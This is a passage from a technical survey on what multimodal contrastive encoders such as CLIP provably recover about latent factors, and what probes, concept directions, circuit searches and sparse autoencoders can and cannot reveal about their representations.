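A reconstruction loss trains a decoder to rebuild the picture from its representation, so the encoder has to keep the lighting, though not separately from other factors. The encoder could store the sum of lighting and position, because the decoder can subtract the position if another output provides it. Isolating a modality-specific factor therefore requires a further assumption.

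*Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Biomedical Observations* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses the causal links between modalities. In its model, each modality has its own factors, which can influence the factors behind other modalities. For example, a chest X-ray reflects lung density and heart size. These may influence lung capacity and heart mass, which may affect an electrocardiogram.

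Recovery takes two steps. The first recovers each modality's factors as a block. It requires these factors to influence the other modalities strongly enough, but no other modality has to record them in full. This condition is weaker than the exact sharing that Yao and colleagues require. The second step separates the factors within each block by looking for the description with the fewest causal links between modalities. This structural sparsity limits the number of links between factors, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many directions are active for each input.

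A small example shows why counting links can work. Let $a$ be lung density and $b$ heart size, and suppose that lung capacity and heart mass are

$$c=a+\text{noise},\qquad d=b+\text{noise}.$$

The true factors give two links between the modalities, $c=a+\text{noise}$ and $d=b+\text{noise}$. An encoder might instead represent the X-ray by $a'=a+b$ and $b'=a-b$. Then $c=(a'+b')/2+\text{noise}$ and $d=(a'-b')/2+\text{noise}$, which makes four links, so the true factors give the sparser description.

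But the rule fails if the true relations are $c=a+b+\text{noise}$ and $d=a-b+\text{noise}$. The true factors then have four links and the mixed ones have two, so the rule selects the mixed ones. Retraining would not reveal the error, because the rule would select the same wrong factors in every run. The theorems exclude such cases by assuming that any mixing of the true factors adds links.

The rule can also fail for a factor without links. In the first example, if the X-ray's exposure has no effect on the other modalities, an output that adds lung density to exposure creates no new link. Sun and colleagues use "modality-specific" for information that affects one modality and is independent of everything else, and their method removes such information. It recovers only factors with causal connections to other modalities, so it would not recover lighting chosen at random for each picture.

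Sun and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder together with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that models the distribution of the factors, and add constraints for sparsity and conditional independence. On a human dataset that includes sleep monitoring and body measurements, the links they find agree with established biomedical research. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that the method separated the factors, because the same broad links could appear even if each output mixed several of them.

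Sun and colleagues cite evidence that many biological systems are sparse. Checking whether the true factors give the sparsest description is harder, because it requires knowing the factors. An intervention could test this. If a drug changed only lung density, for instance, only one of the X-ray encoder's outputs should change.

### When some factors are shared and others are not

*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* combines the two approaches. Modalities can share some factors and also have their own, and the paper states a component-wise theorem for both kinds. Its training loss has four terms:

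- a reconstruction error for each modality
- an alignment term that pulls matching outputs of different modalities together
- a sparsity penalty on the learned causal links
- a penalty on causal loops

The alignment term first matches outputs by solving an optimal transport problem, pairing them so that their total mismatch is as small as possible. The user fixes the number of matches in advance.

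The theorem allows causal links from shared factors to modality-specific ones, but not in the other direction. It assumes that mixing the factors would add links, and that the learned graph has no more links between certain groups of modalities than the true graph does. Checking the second condition requires the true graph. A sparsity penalty encourages the condition to hold but does not guarantee it.

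The paper also imposes a condition on how modalities share factors, which it describes as no factor being common to all of them. The formula is stricter. It requires each modality to have another with which it shares no factor, even indirectly through a third modality. If shape is removed from the robot example, no factor is common to all three modalities, but each pair still shares one, so the condition fails. If every modality also shares a factor with another, meeting the condition requires at least four modalities in two separate groups. Statistical tests cannot easily show that real data meet the condition, because a causal link between two modalities also makes them dependent.

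The table gives the results on simulated data with two, three and four modalities. Daunhawer and colleagues' contrastive method can handle only two.

| Method | R², two | R², three | R², four | MCC, two | MCC, three | MCC, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.29 | – | – | 0.20 | – | – |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
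| The paper's own method | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The paper's own method has the highest R² throughout, so its representations preserve the most information about the factors. Component-wise recovery should produce a high MCC, but the method never has the highest MCC. With two and four modalities, the highest MCC belongs to the method of Yao and colleagues, which is only guaranteed to recover blocks of factors. An MCC of 0.63 to 0.76 is also lower than the 0.80 in our earlier example, where a rotation mixed position and colour. The outputs therefore seem to keep most of the information but still mix the factors.

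The method did much better on simulated gene-expression data, reaching an MCC of 0.98. But the best competing method scored 0.97, so even there the new theorem's contribution is hard to see.

None of these component-wise results applies to a CLIP-style loss alone. They depend on reconstruction to keep the modality-specific factors and on sparsity to separate them, and CLIP's training uses neither. Adding a reconstruction term to CLIP would not be enough, because the assumptions about causal links would also have to hold.

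### Data that come only in pairs

Collecting a picture, a caption and a touch recording of every object is expensive, while separate datasets that each pair two of these are easier to find. In *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask what can be recovered if no example includes all the modalities.

Suppose one dataset pairs pictures with captions and another pairs pictures with touch recordings. The picture's shared factors are shape, colour and position. Captions respond to the first two, and touch recordings respond to shape and position. Li and colleagues prove that the three factors can be recovered as a block if every small change in them affects at least one of the picture's partners. Formally, let the matrix $A_j$ describe how partner $j$ responds to small changes in the shared factors. There must be matrices $L_j$ such that

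$$\sum_j L_jA_j=I.$$

No single partner modality has to respond to every factor. Suppose recovering three shared factors requires three independent directions of response, and three partners supply one, two and one of them. Recovery may still be possible without the first or third partner, but not without the second, because the other two supply at most two directions.

The proof compares two models that fit all the observed pairs equally well. Suppose that changing the second model's picture-specific factors corresponded to a change in the true shared factors. With the caption held fixed, the shared factors could change only in ways that do not affect the caption, and the same is true of touch. But by assumption, every change in the shared factors affects at least one of the two, so the shared factors cannot change at all.

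This result covers the combined block and, unlike the merging rule of Yao and colleagues, does not require the factors to be independent. But it applies to generative models that reproduce the distribution of every observed pair, not to contrastive encoders. The condition on responses also cannot be measured directly on real data, because it involves derivatives with respect to unknown factors.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues add a component-wise theorem that again relies on sparsity. The theorem assumes that modalities never observed together have no causal links beyond the factors they share. The training data cannot confirm this because they contain no examples of those pairs. Collecting even a few of the missing pairs would let researchers look for violations.

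Their experiments test whether the approach is useful, not whether it recovers known factors. They connected 3D point clouds and touch to Qwen3-Omni, a language model that also accepts images, audio and video, without changing the model. Training combined reconstruction with a CLIP-style loss. On ModelNet40, a test with 40 object categories, the system reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for an earlier design connected to the same language model.

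Accuracy fell to 54.7% without the contrastive loss and to 4.1% without reconstruction, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that reconstruction keeps the representation informative, but this does not explain the size of the second drop. Skipping the first training stage altogether still gave 47.3%, so training that stage with the contrastive loss alone was worse than not training it at all. This suggests that the first stage's output did not suit the second stage, which makes the 4.1% a poor measure of how much information contrastive learning discards.

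## What probes, directions and single units can recover in principle

A researcher studying a trained encoder usually has its representations and perhaps some labelled pictures. Suppose two encoders have the same loss, but the first output tracks position in one and a mixture of position and colour in the other. Training could have produced either. If the researcher interprets the first output as a single concept, they will be right about only one of these encoders, and they can't tell from the loss which one they have.

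Labels can resolve the ambiguity in the recovered factors, and so can further assumptions about the factors, such as the independence that ICA relies on. How much ambiguity remains to be resolved depends on the class of recovery. The theorems are about encoders, so any limits on interpretability methods are inferences from them and hold only under the theorems' assumptions. With enough labelled pictures, the classes of recovery correspond to probes, directions and single units as follows.

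| What the theorem guarantees | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe or concept direction | Single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block recovery | Works | May fail | May mix factors |
| Linear recovery | Works | Works | May mix factors |
| Component-wise recovery | Works | Works, apart from any distortion | Work |

A concept direction is a vector in representation space along which one concept increases. The distortion in the last row can be mild. For example, if an output is the cube of position, a linear probe still explains 84% of the variance in position.

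### Block recovery and flexible decoders

Under block recovery, the representation determines the content, so a flexible enough regression can recover shape and position from it. The theorem doesn't imply that either factor corresponds to a fixed direction in the representation. In the twisted square, adding a fixed vector to a representation shifts position by different amounts in different scenes and usually changes the other factor too.

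It doesn't rule out a direction either. The relation was close to linear in Cai and colleagues' simulations but strongly nonlinear on Rusak and colleagues' rendered scenes. Whether an encoder that recovers a block has concept directions therefore has to be measured in each case.

A nonlinear probe's success is limited evidence about what an encoder has learned, because the theorems assume that the picture determines all its factors. A sufficiently flexible regression could therefore predict both position and lighting directly from the pixels. Training makes the encoder leave lighting out, so a flexible probe's failure on lighting, together with its success on position, is more informative about the encoder than the success alone.

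More flexible methods also cause a problem when researchers look for an algorithm rather than a factor. Researchers often use interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with values from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm. An alignment map translates between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, an arbitrarily complex map can make any network match any algorithm perfectly. Nonlinear maps achieved over 80% accuracy on such interventions even in networks with random, untrained weights.

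Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this, but a linear map can miss content that the encoder has stored nonlinearly, which block recovery allows. There is no general solution, but in a toy model one can run the same analysis on an untrained network and see how well it still succeeds.

### Linear recovery and concept directions

If a model recovers the factors up to a linear map, a linear probe can read them from its representation. When that linear relation is exact and the labels contain no errors, eleven suitably varied labelled pictures are enough to fit a probe for ten factors and a constant.

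However, the direction used to read a concept can differ from the direction that changes it. Suppose the outputs are $u = p + 0.6c$ and $v = 0.8c$, where $p$ is position and $c$ is colour. Moving the object changes only $u$, so the representation moves along (1, 0). A linear probe for position has to subtract the contribution of colour, $p = u - 0.75v$, so its weight vector is (1, −0.75), which is 37 degrees away from (1, 0). Adding that weight vector to a representation would change the colour as well as the position.

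If recovery is up to a rotation, the two directions coincide, so it matters in practice whether a theorem proves recovery up to a rotation or only up to some invertible matrix.

A popular way to find the direction that changes a concept is to subtract the average representation of pictures without the concept from the average of those with it. This works if the factors are independent. If position and colour are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the averages for objects on the right and on the left also differ in colour, by half as much as they differ in position. The estimated direction is then off by 27 degrees even with perfect linear recovery, while a regression with enough labels still finds the exact weights for reading position.

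### A rotation by 45 degrees

Let position and colour be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, with colour running from red to blue. One pair of encoders outputs $(p, c)$. The other outputs

$$u=\frac{p+c}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{c-p}{\sqrt2}.$$

Rotating image and caption vectors together changes no dot product, so both pairs of encoders have the same loss.

Position equals $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ and colour equals $(u+v)/\sqrt2$, so the linear R² is 1. But the outputs $u$ and $v$ each have an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71. No other rotation of these two factors gives a lower MCC.

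Looking at example pictures wouldn't reveal the problem. The pictures with the highest $u$ show blue objects on the far right, so a researcher might name the unit "blue and on the right". But a blue object in the centre and a purple one on the far right both have $u = 0.71$. The unit adds up two unrelated quantities, colour and horizontal position, and does not specifically detect the combination in its name.

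A higher MCC would not be reassuring here either. With two such factors, the MCC averaged over all rotations is 0.90, so a toy model can seem to have found the right axes by luck. With ten factors, a random rotation scores only about 0.5, so a high score is far more convincing.

In this example a method without labels could still find the axes, because the rotated outputs fill a diamond instead of a square. If $u$ is at its maximum of 1.41, $v$ must be 0, so the two outputs are dependent. ICA can detect this dependence and undo the rotation if the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian. Assuming sparsity can also determine the axes.

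The theorems guarantee that a single output is meaningful on its own only when recovery is component-wise. This requires either a loss that treats some directions differently from others or extra constraints. CLIP's dot product treats all directions alike. Something outside the loss, such as an activation function applied to each output separately, might still favour certain axes, but the theorems don't cover that.

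### Probes for factors the encoder discarded

If no caption mentions lighting, an optimal image encoder discards it, so even a powerful probe for lighting should fail.

A probe can also succeed on a factor that the encoder doesn't respond to directly. Suppose position $p$ and an independent factor $\varepsilon$ each have variance 1, and lighting is $\ell = 0.8p + 0.6\varepsilon$. If an encoder outputs only position, a probe can still predict 64% of the variance in lighting. A probe gets the same score on an encoder that responds to lighting directly but whose single output is $\ell + 0.75\eta$, where $\eta$ is an unrelated factor with variance 1.

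Rendering the scene again with only the lighting changed distinguishes the two encoders, because only the second encoder's output changes. Like the content shuffle of Daunhawer and colleagues, this intervention breaks the link between position and lighting that the probe can exploit.

| | Representation moves when only lighting changes | Representation stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for lighting succeeds | The encoder responds to lighting | The probe reads a cause or a correlate |
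| Probe for lighting fails | The encoder responds in a form, or to a degree, that the probe misses | The encoder discarded lighting |

The size of the movement matters as well, so it helps to compare it with the movement that a change in position causes.

This distinction matters when trying to remove a concept. The first encoder doesn't encode lighting, and the direction that predicts lighting is the position axis. Projecting out that direction would make lighting unpredictable by deleting position.

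Clean interventions are hard to make on photographs because edits, like augmentations, can change several factors at once and produce combinations that never occurred in training. A renderer can change one factor at a time, but it can still produce combinations that were absent from training.

### Agreement between models and agreement with the truth

Researchers who can't check a representation against true factors often check it against another network's. An early theorem on contrastive learning supports exactly this comparison and nothing beyond it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that choose the right partner $y$ of an input $x$ from a set $S$ of candidates with probability

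$$p(y\mid x,S)=\frac{e^{f(x)^{\top}g(y)}}{\sum_{y'\in S}e^{f(x)^{\top}g(y')}}.$$

CLIP-style training fits this form if $x$ is an image, $S$ holds the captions in the batch, and one encoder absorbs the temperature. Many language models also fit it, with the preceding text as $x$ and the next token as $y$. If two models with the same output dimension give the same probabilities, the theorem implies that $f'(x)=Af(x)$ and $g'(y)=Bg(y)$ for some invertible matrices $A$ and $B$.

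The proof takes a few lines. Divide the probabilities of two candidates $y_a$ and $y_b$, so that the sum in the denominator cancels, and take logarithms. Because the two models agree,

$$\left(g'(y_a)-g'(y_b)\right)^{\top}f'(x)=\left(g(y_a)-g(y_b)\right)^{\top}f(x).$$

With $M$ outputs, the difference vectors from $M$ such pairs of candidates form the columns of matrices $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^{\top}f'(x)=L^{\top}f(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible, $f'$ is a linear function of $f$. Roeder and colleagues call this invertibility requirement the diversity condition, and a classifier needs at least $M+1$ classes to meet it. Zaliaduonis and colleagues use the same name for a different condition.

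The argument does not involve hidden factors. Zimmermann and colleagues name this as the difference from their theorem, which relates a model to the process that generated the data. To see how large the difference can be, let $w$ be the twisted version of position and colour, which is still uniform on the square, and suppose that pairs differ by normally distributed amounts in $w$ instead of in $(p,c)$. With the matching loss, every optimal encoder is then an affine function of $w$. Encoders from different training runs therefore differ only by an affine map, but a linear probe on any of them explains only 20% of the variance in position.

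Roeder and colleagues found this kind of agreement in trained networks. In a self-supervised task on CIFAR-10 photographs, pairs of networks became more linearly similar with longer training, more data and larger models. They also compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were much more alike across models than three earlier ones, which is consistent with the theorem, since it covers only the layer that enters the dot product. This is only a loose test because the four models differ in width and don't give identical probabilities.

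The agreement seems tighter for image-text models. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared independently trained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families. After they subtracted the mean vectors, a rotation or reflection $Q$ mapped one model's image vectors approximately onto another's. They fitted $Q$ on images alone, but it also brought the two models' text vectors much closer together.

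They prove that this must happen if two models give the same similarities on a small set of images and texts. This is partly because two encoders whose outputs have length one can't offset each other's distortions. If the outputs are varied enough, the matrix $A$ in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues must then be orthogonal, and $B$ must equal $A$.

Gupta and colleagues explain why models trained on different collections should give the same similarities. They assume that each collection is a filtered sample of one underlying distribution of image-text pairs, and that images and texts are filtered independently of each other. A filter that keeps a pair only if the caption suits the image would break the independence assumption.

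The finding means that a direction found in one model can probably be carried over to another with $Q$. Single outputs generally don't keep their meaning, because a rotation mixes them. The finding also doesn't show that the direction is a true factor, because the models will still agree if the captions lead all of them to discard size, or to store position and colour in the same curved form.

### Circuits and attributions

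The results so far concern a network's outputs rather than its circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular task. The contrastive theorems neither support nor rule out any particular circuit, because they describe the map from factors to representation at the optimum, and many networks can compute the same map. This would be true even if the representation were unique.

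Attribution methods divide the credit for a result among parts of the model or the input. Rotating the outputs changes the credit each output gets, but not the credit each pixel gets. Take an image with position 0.8 and colour 0.6 and a caption with position 0.8 and colour −0.6. Their dot product is 0.28, with position contributing 0.64 and colour −0.36. After the 45-degree rotation the total is still 0.28, but each output contributes 0.14, so the contributions no longer show the mismatch in colour. Pixel attributions stay the same because they depend only on how the total responds to the picture, which the rotation doesn't change.

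Recent work on other kinds of network suggests that explanations of a network's inner workings need not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for matches, finding 159 perfect ones, with at least one for each algorithm.

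When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, up to about four gates.

Real language models also have more than one sufficient circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that identify who receives something in a sentence with two names, penalising overlap with subnetworks already found. Two of these subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total. Both solved the task in every test sentence, and they shared 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would share.

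It is less clear whether GPT-2 itself uses both. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first subnetwork, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though the remaining network still contained 93% of the second subnetwork's connections. Either the missing 7% are essential or the rest of the network interferes. In both cases, a subnetwork's ability to do the task in isolation does not necessarily mean that it does the task within the full model.

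Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a milder interpretation. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but each worked broadly on the others' inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core retained at least 99% of the performance. They conclude that a circuit search samples one circuit from a set of equivalent circuits. Their tests did detect the difference in a control task where the network used two different rules.

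The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because a search that penalises overlap will find the extremes. The answer may also depend on the input. In a smaller study, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each push a model towards a wrong answer in 17 of 28 question chains. This was less common when the model was confident, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the data.

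A claim about a circuit could specify the changes under which it still holds, just as the theorems on contrastive learning specify the distortions they allow. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic position that an explanation need only predict or control behaviour. When an encoder recovers the latent factors up to a linear map, a linear probe meets that standard even though no single encoder output is meaningful on its own.

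### Planting concepts in a toy model

Researchers often build known concepts into a toy model's data and test whether an interpretability method finds them. But the encoder may not represent every concept in the data. If the captions never mention size, for example, a method that reports no feature for size is correct, and a benchmark that counts this as a miss is wrong.

It therefore makes sense to measure what information the representation retains after training before testing the method, by running a flexible probe on new scenes and intervening on one factor at a time. The method's results can then be compared with that measurement. The table draws on the theorems and the synthetic-data experiments, and its last two columns are inferences from them.

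| Planted concept | What survives training | Method that could find it | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous content, one output per content factor | The content as a block | Nonlinear probe | Nonlinear R² on new scenes, next to that of an untrained encoder |
| Continuous content, too few outputs | Part of the content, or a mixture | Nonlinear probe, in part | R² relative to the best that any probe achieves |
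| Factors uniform on a sphere that all change equally within pairs | All factors, up to a rotation | Linear probe or concept direction | Linear R² on new scenes |
| Factors uniform on a sphere that all change by different amounts, with AnInfoNCE | Each factor in its own output | Inspection of single outputs | MCC, next to that of a random rotation |
| A single angle such as hue, uniform on a circle | A circle in two outputs | Linear probe for sine and cosine | R² for sine and cosine together |
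| Discrete content with few values | The content, often with some style | Classifier | Accuracy compared with guessing |
| Style that captions usually get right, with spare outputs | Often the style too | Probe plus intervention | R² on scenes with independently drawn factors |
| A factor that captions never mention | Only what other factors reveal about it | None | Rate of false discoveries, checked by intervention |

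## Sparse autoencoders on contrastive embeddings

Nobody has labels for every factor behind a web photograph, so researchers often look for concept directions without labels. This requires a further assumption about the concepts. Sparse autoencoders assume that concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few of the thousands a model may represent appear in any one picture or caption.

### How sparsity can fix the axes

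A sparse autoencoder turns a representation $x$ into a code $z$ and then rebuilds $x$ from the code:

$$z=\Pi(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_{i=1}^{K}z_i d_i .$$

The unit vectors $d_i$ are the atoms of the dictionary, and $z_i$ is the strength of atom $i$. There are usually several times as many atoms as dimensions. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the atoms to minimise the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, while $\Pi$ keeps most strengths at zero. In the oldest version, $\Pi$ sets negative values to zero and the loss includes an $L^1$ penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values for each input. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest values across a batch, with an average of $k$ per input, so complicated pictures can use more atoms than simple ones.

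Suppose dogs and umbrellas each appear in 10% of pictures, independently and with varying prominence, and an encoder represents them along perpendicular directions. If the autoencoder's atoms lie along these directions, an average of 0.2 atoms are active per picture. If we rotate both atoms by 45 degrees, reconstruction is still perfect, but every picture with a dog or an umbrella now needs both atoms, so the average rises to 0.38. The sparsity constraint therefore distinguishes two sets of axes that have the same contrastive loss.

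Every object has some position and some colour, so neither factor is sparse. If both are uniform between −1 and 1, the $L^1$ penalty, which is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, averages 1.00 along the true axes and 0.94 along axes rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated axes mix the two factors most, yet they give the lowest average penalty of any perpendicular pair. A sparsity penalty can therefore favour the wrong axes when factors are always present, although it helps with concepts that are usually absent.

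### When a sparse code is unique

Two things have to be unique: the code for a given dictionary, and the dictionary itself.

For the code, the standard condition uses the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. If

$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1},$$

no vector has two different exact codes with at most $k$ active atoms each. Subtracting one such code from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that adds up to zero. But the matrix of dot products among $2k$ atoms has ones on its diagonal, and the other $2k-1$ entries in each row add up to less than one in absolute value. Such a matrix is invertible, so the atoms are linearly independent and no such combination exists.

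Dictionaries for CLIP are far from meeting this condition. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses eight times as many atoms as dimensions, with 20 atoms active. For CLIP's 512 outputs that means 4,096 atoms, and the condition requires a coherence below 0.026. By a general bound, 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.041, so no dictionary of this size qualifies, and even the best one would guarantee unique codes only up to 12 active atoms. The trained dictionaries have coherences between 0.50 and 0.99, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single active atom. However, the condition covers the worst case, and most codes may still be unique when it fails.

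Suppose every observation has two active dictionary atoms, all pairs of atoms occur, their strengths vary freely and there is no noise. Observations that use the same pair lie in the plane spanned by its two atoms. If any four atoms are linearly independent, two of these planes meet in a line exactly when their pairs share an atom, and the line runs along that atom. The data therefore determine all the atoms up to order, sign and scale if we know how many there are. When the dictionary has more atoms than there are concepts, training can give a combination such as "red cube" its own atom.

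### Concepts that occur together

The requirement that strengths vary freely is easy to break. Suppose 5% of pictures show a horse without a saddle, 5% show a horse with one, and no saddle appears without a horse. The horse and saddle directions are perpendicular, and both have the same fixed strength whenever they are present. A dictionary of the true atoms then uses an average of 0.15 active atoms per picture. A dictionary whose atoms are the horse direction and the rescaled sum of the two directions uses only 0.10, because every picture of a horse, with or without a saddle, needs just one atom.

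The sparser dictionary is the wrong one. Its first atom points exactly along the horse direction but is inactive for saddled horses. Someone who looked only at the pictures that activate it most would call it a horse detector. More data of the same kind would not help, but pictures in which the saddle's prominence varied independently of the horse's would.

### Concepts that curve

Hue poses a different problem, because a sparse autoencoder can divide the colour wheel in many equally correct ways. An encoder that recovers hue up to a rotation places it on a circle in two outputs. Eight evenly spaced atoms, with one active at a time, then explain 95% of the variance, and sixteen explain 99%. Rotating all eight atoms by ten degrees changes neither the error nor the sparsity, so two training runs can divide the wheel at different places.

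In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study such cases in general. They distinguish two ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold, which here means a curved, low-dimensional shape such as a circle or a helix. In capture, a small group of atoms spans the whole shape, and the same group is active at every point. In tiling, each atom covers a part of the shape, as in the hue example.

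Their theorem gives conditions for capture. If $k$ atoms span the $k$-dimensional space around the shape, the coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$, and the reconstruction error is small, an idealised sparse coding procedure will use those atoms. The theorem takes the dictionary as given, so it does not show that training finds such a dictionary. It also allows negative strengths, which most sparse autoencoders rule out. With positive strengths, two atoms cover less than half of a circle around the origin. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart cover the whole circle, but their coherence of 0.5 exceeds the limit of 1/3 for a two-dimensional shape.

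To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues mixed 48 known shapes of eight types in 128 dimensions and trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active atoms. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared atoms. Using many more led to what they call dilution, where redundant atoms were active at every point.

In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a shape such as the sequence of years took many more atoms than the shape has dimensions. Some atoms responded to the last digit of the year and others to the decade. No single atom corresponds to the factor "year", although a group of them encodes it. The researchers could recover some groups from which atoms tend to be active together, but they consider this a workaround because many atoms respond to several things.

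These results come from a language model, and contrastive encoders may organise their concepts differently, but the geometric point still applies. If an encoder is guaranteed only to achieve block recovery, even a factor whose values lie on a straight line, such as position, can follow a curve in the representation, and a sparse autoencoder may then split it among many atoms.

### What repeated training reproduces

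If a dictionary were unique, training twice on the same representations should give the same atoms. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this on SigLIP2, a successor of CLIP, in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained five autoencoders with 4,096 atoms each from different random starting points, then matched the atoms between each pair of runs as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity between matched atoms was only 0.16.

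The disagreement comes from atoms that contribute little to reconstruction. The 512 most active atoms account for about 99% of total activation, and their average similarity across runs was 0.92. They contribute 0.115 to the overall average, so the other 3,584 atoms average at most about 0.05, no higher than the similarity between unrelated directions.

This is encouraging for common concepts, but less so for rare ones, which are often the reason for using such a large dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues also found that individual atoms depend strongly on the type of autoencoder and its training, although different autoencoders agreed well on the overall geometry of a given shape. They discuss this result alongside Paulo and Belrose's (2025) earlier finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

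Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that the atoms are the true factors. In the horse example, every run could find the same wrong atoms, because those atoms give the sparsest code.

### The modality gap

Researchers who train an autoencoder on image and text vectors together must make another choice because of the modality gap, the separation between the two kinds of vector. For CLIP's ViT-B/32 model on pairs from LAION-400M, the mean image and text vectors are 0.72 apart, although all vectors have length one. For SigLIP2, the distance is 1.08.

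Papadimitriou and colleagues found that almost all atoms are active for only one modality. This held for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, which unlike the other three is an autoregressive model. Yet many of the atoms are nearly perpendicular to the directions that separate images from texts, so they seem to carry meaning that both modalities share. An image atom and a text atom for "dog" might point in almost the same direction. To find such partners, the researchers compute a bridge score for image atom $i$ and text atom $j$:

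$$B_{ij}=\mathbb E\!\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\right]\,d_i^{\top}d_j .$$

It is high if the two atoms are often active for the two halves of a pair and also point in similar directions.

But a pair of matching atoms need not reflect a division in the encoder. If an encoder represented dogs identically in both modalities, an autoencoder could still learn two copies of the same atom and use one for images and the other for captions. The reconstruction error and the number of active atoms would be the same as with one shared atom, so an ordinary autoencoder's training objective would not favor either version.

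### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues add a term that breaks this tie. Their generative model draws a sparse vector of independent concepts, and each modality has its own generator that turns this vector into an observation. The pretrained encoder followed by the autoencoder should recover the concepts from the observation. The model requires each generator to be locally invertible. Taken literally, this means that two scenes with slightly different concepts would always have different captions, so captions could not omit any concept. The experiments do not depend on this requirement.

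The energy of an atom is its average squared strength. The Iso-Energy assumption states that a concept both modalities share has the same energy in each:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{images}}\!\left[z_i^2\right]=\mathbb E_{\text{texts}}\!\left[z_i^2\right].$$

This is a weak requirement. An atom satisfies it exactly if it is active with equal strength in 2% of images, all of dogs, and in 2% of captions, all about cars. The training loss is stricter because it compares the codes of true pairs, and codes that match also have matching energies. The loss subtracts a small multiple $\beta$ of the average cosine similarity between an image's code and its caption's code.

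When the weight $\beta$ is below about $10^{-4}$, the term has almost no effect on CLIP's dictionary. Above $10^{-3}$, some atoms become active for every input. These atoms raise the similarity of all pairs but don't represent any concept.

The underlying autoencoder uses matching pursuit. It finds the atom with the largest absolute dot product with $x$, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder, for 20 steps in total. Unlike TopK, it does not select a second, nearly identical atom for the part of $x$ that the first already accounts for.

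### A test with known concepts

To test against known answers, Dhimoïla and colleagues generated vectors directly from a dictionary. Each vector combined one strong atom specific to its modality with 19 atoms for shared concepts. They set the similarities between vectors to resemble CLIP's. In one dataset, the image and text versions of a shared concept pointed in clearly different directions, which violates the assumption, while in the other they were nearly identical.

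The table gives the distance between the learned and true atoms (lower is better) and the average cosine similarity between the learned and true activation patterns (higher is better).

| Shared concepts | Distance, standard | Distance, aligned | Activation match, standard | Activation match, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ between modalities | 0.197 | 0.185 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Identical in both | 0.396 | 0.184 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

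All the autoencoders explained at least 99% of the variance, even though in the second dataset the standard autoencoder used the wrong atoms, many of them active in only one modality. Good reconstruction therefore does not imply recovery. The alignment term helped a lot in the second dataset and did no harm in the first.

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that the aligned version learns the true dictionary. Its atoms are about as close to the true ones as in the first dataset, but an activation match of 0.52 is far from full recovery. The test also starts with vectors constructed as sparse sums. It leaves out contrastive training, which determines whether the concepts reach the representation and in what form.

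### Six pretrained models

To test real models, the researchers trained both versions on a million LAION pairs. They count an atom as shared if between 5% and 95% of its energy comes from images. This range is wide, but they report that most atoms lie close to one of the extremes or to an even split. With the alignment term, most atoms are shared, and reconstruction is only slightly worse. Explained variance falls from 85.9% to 83.7% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and changes less for the other models.

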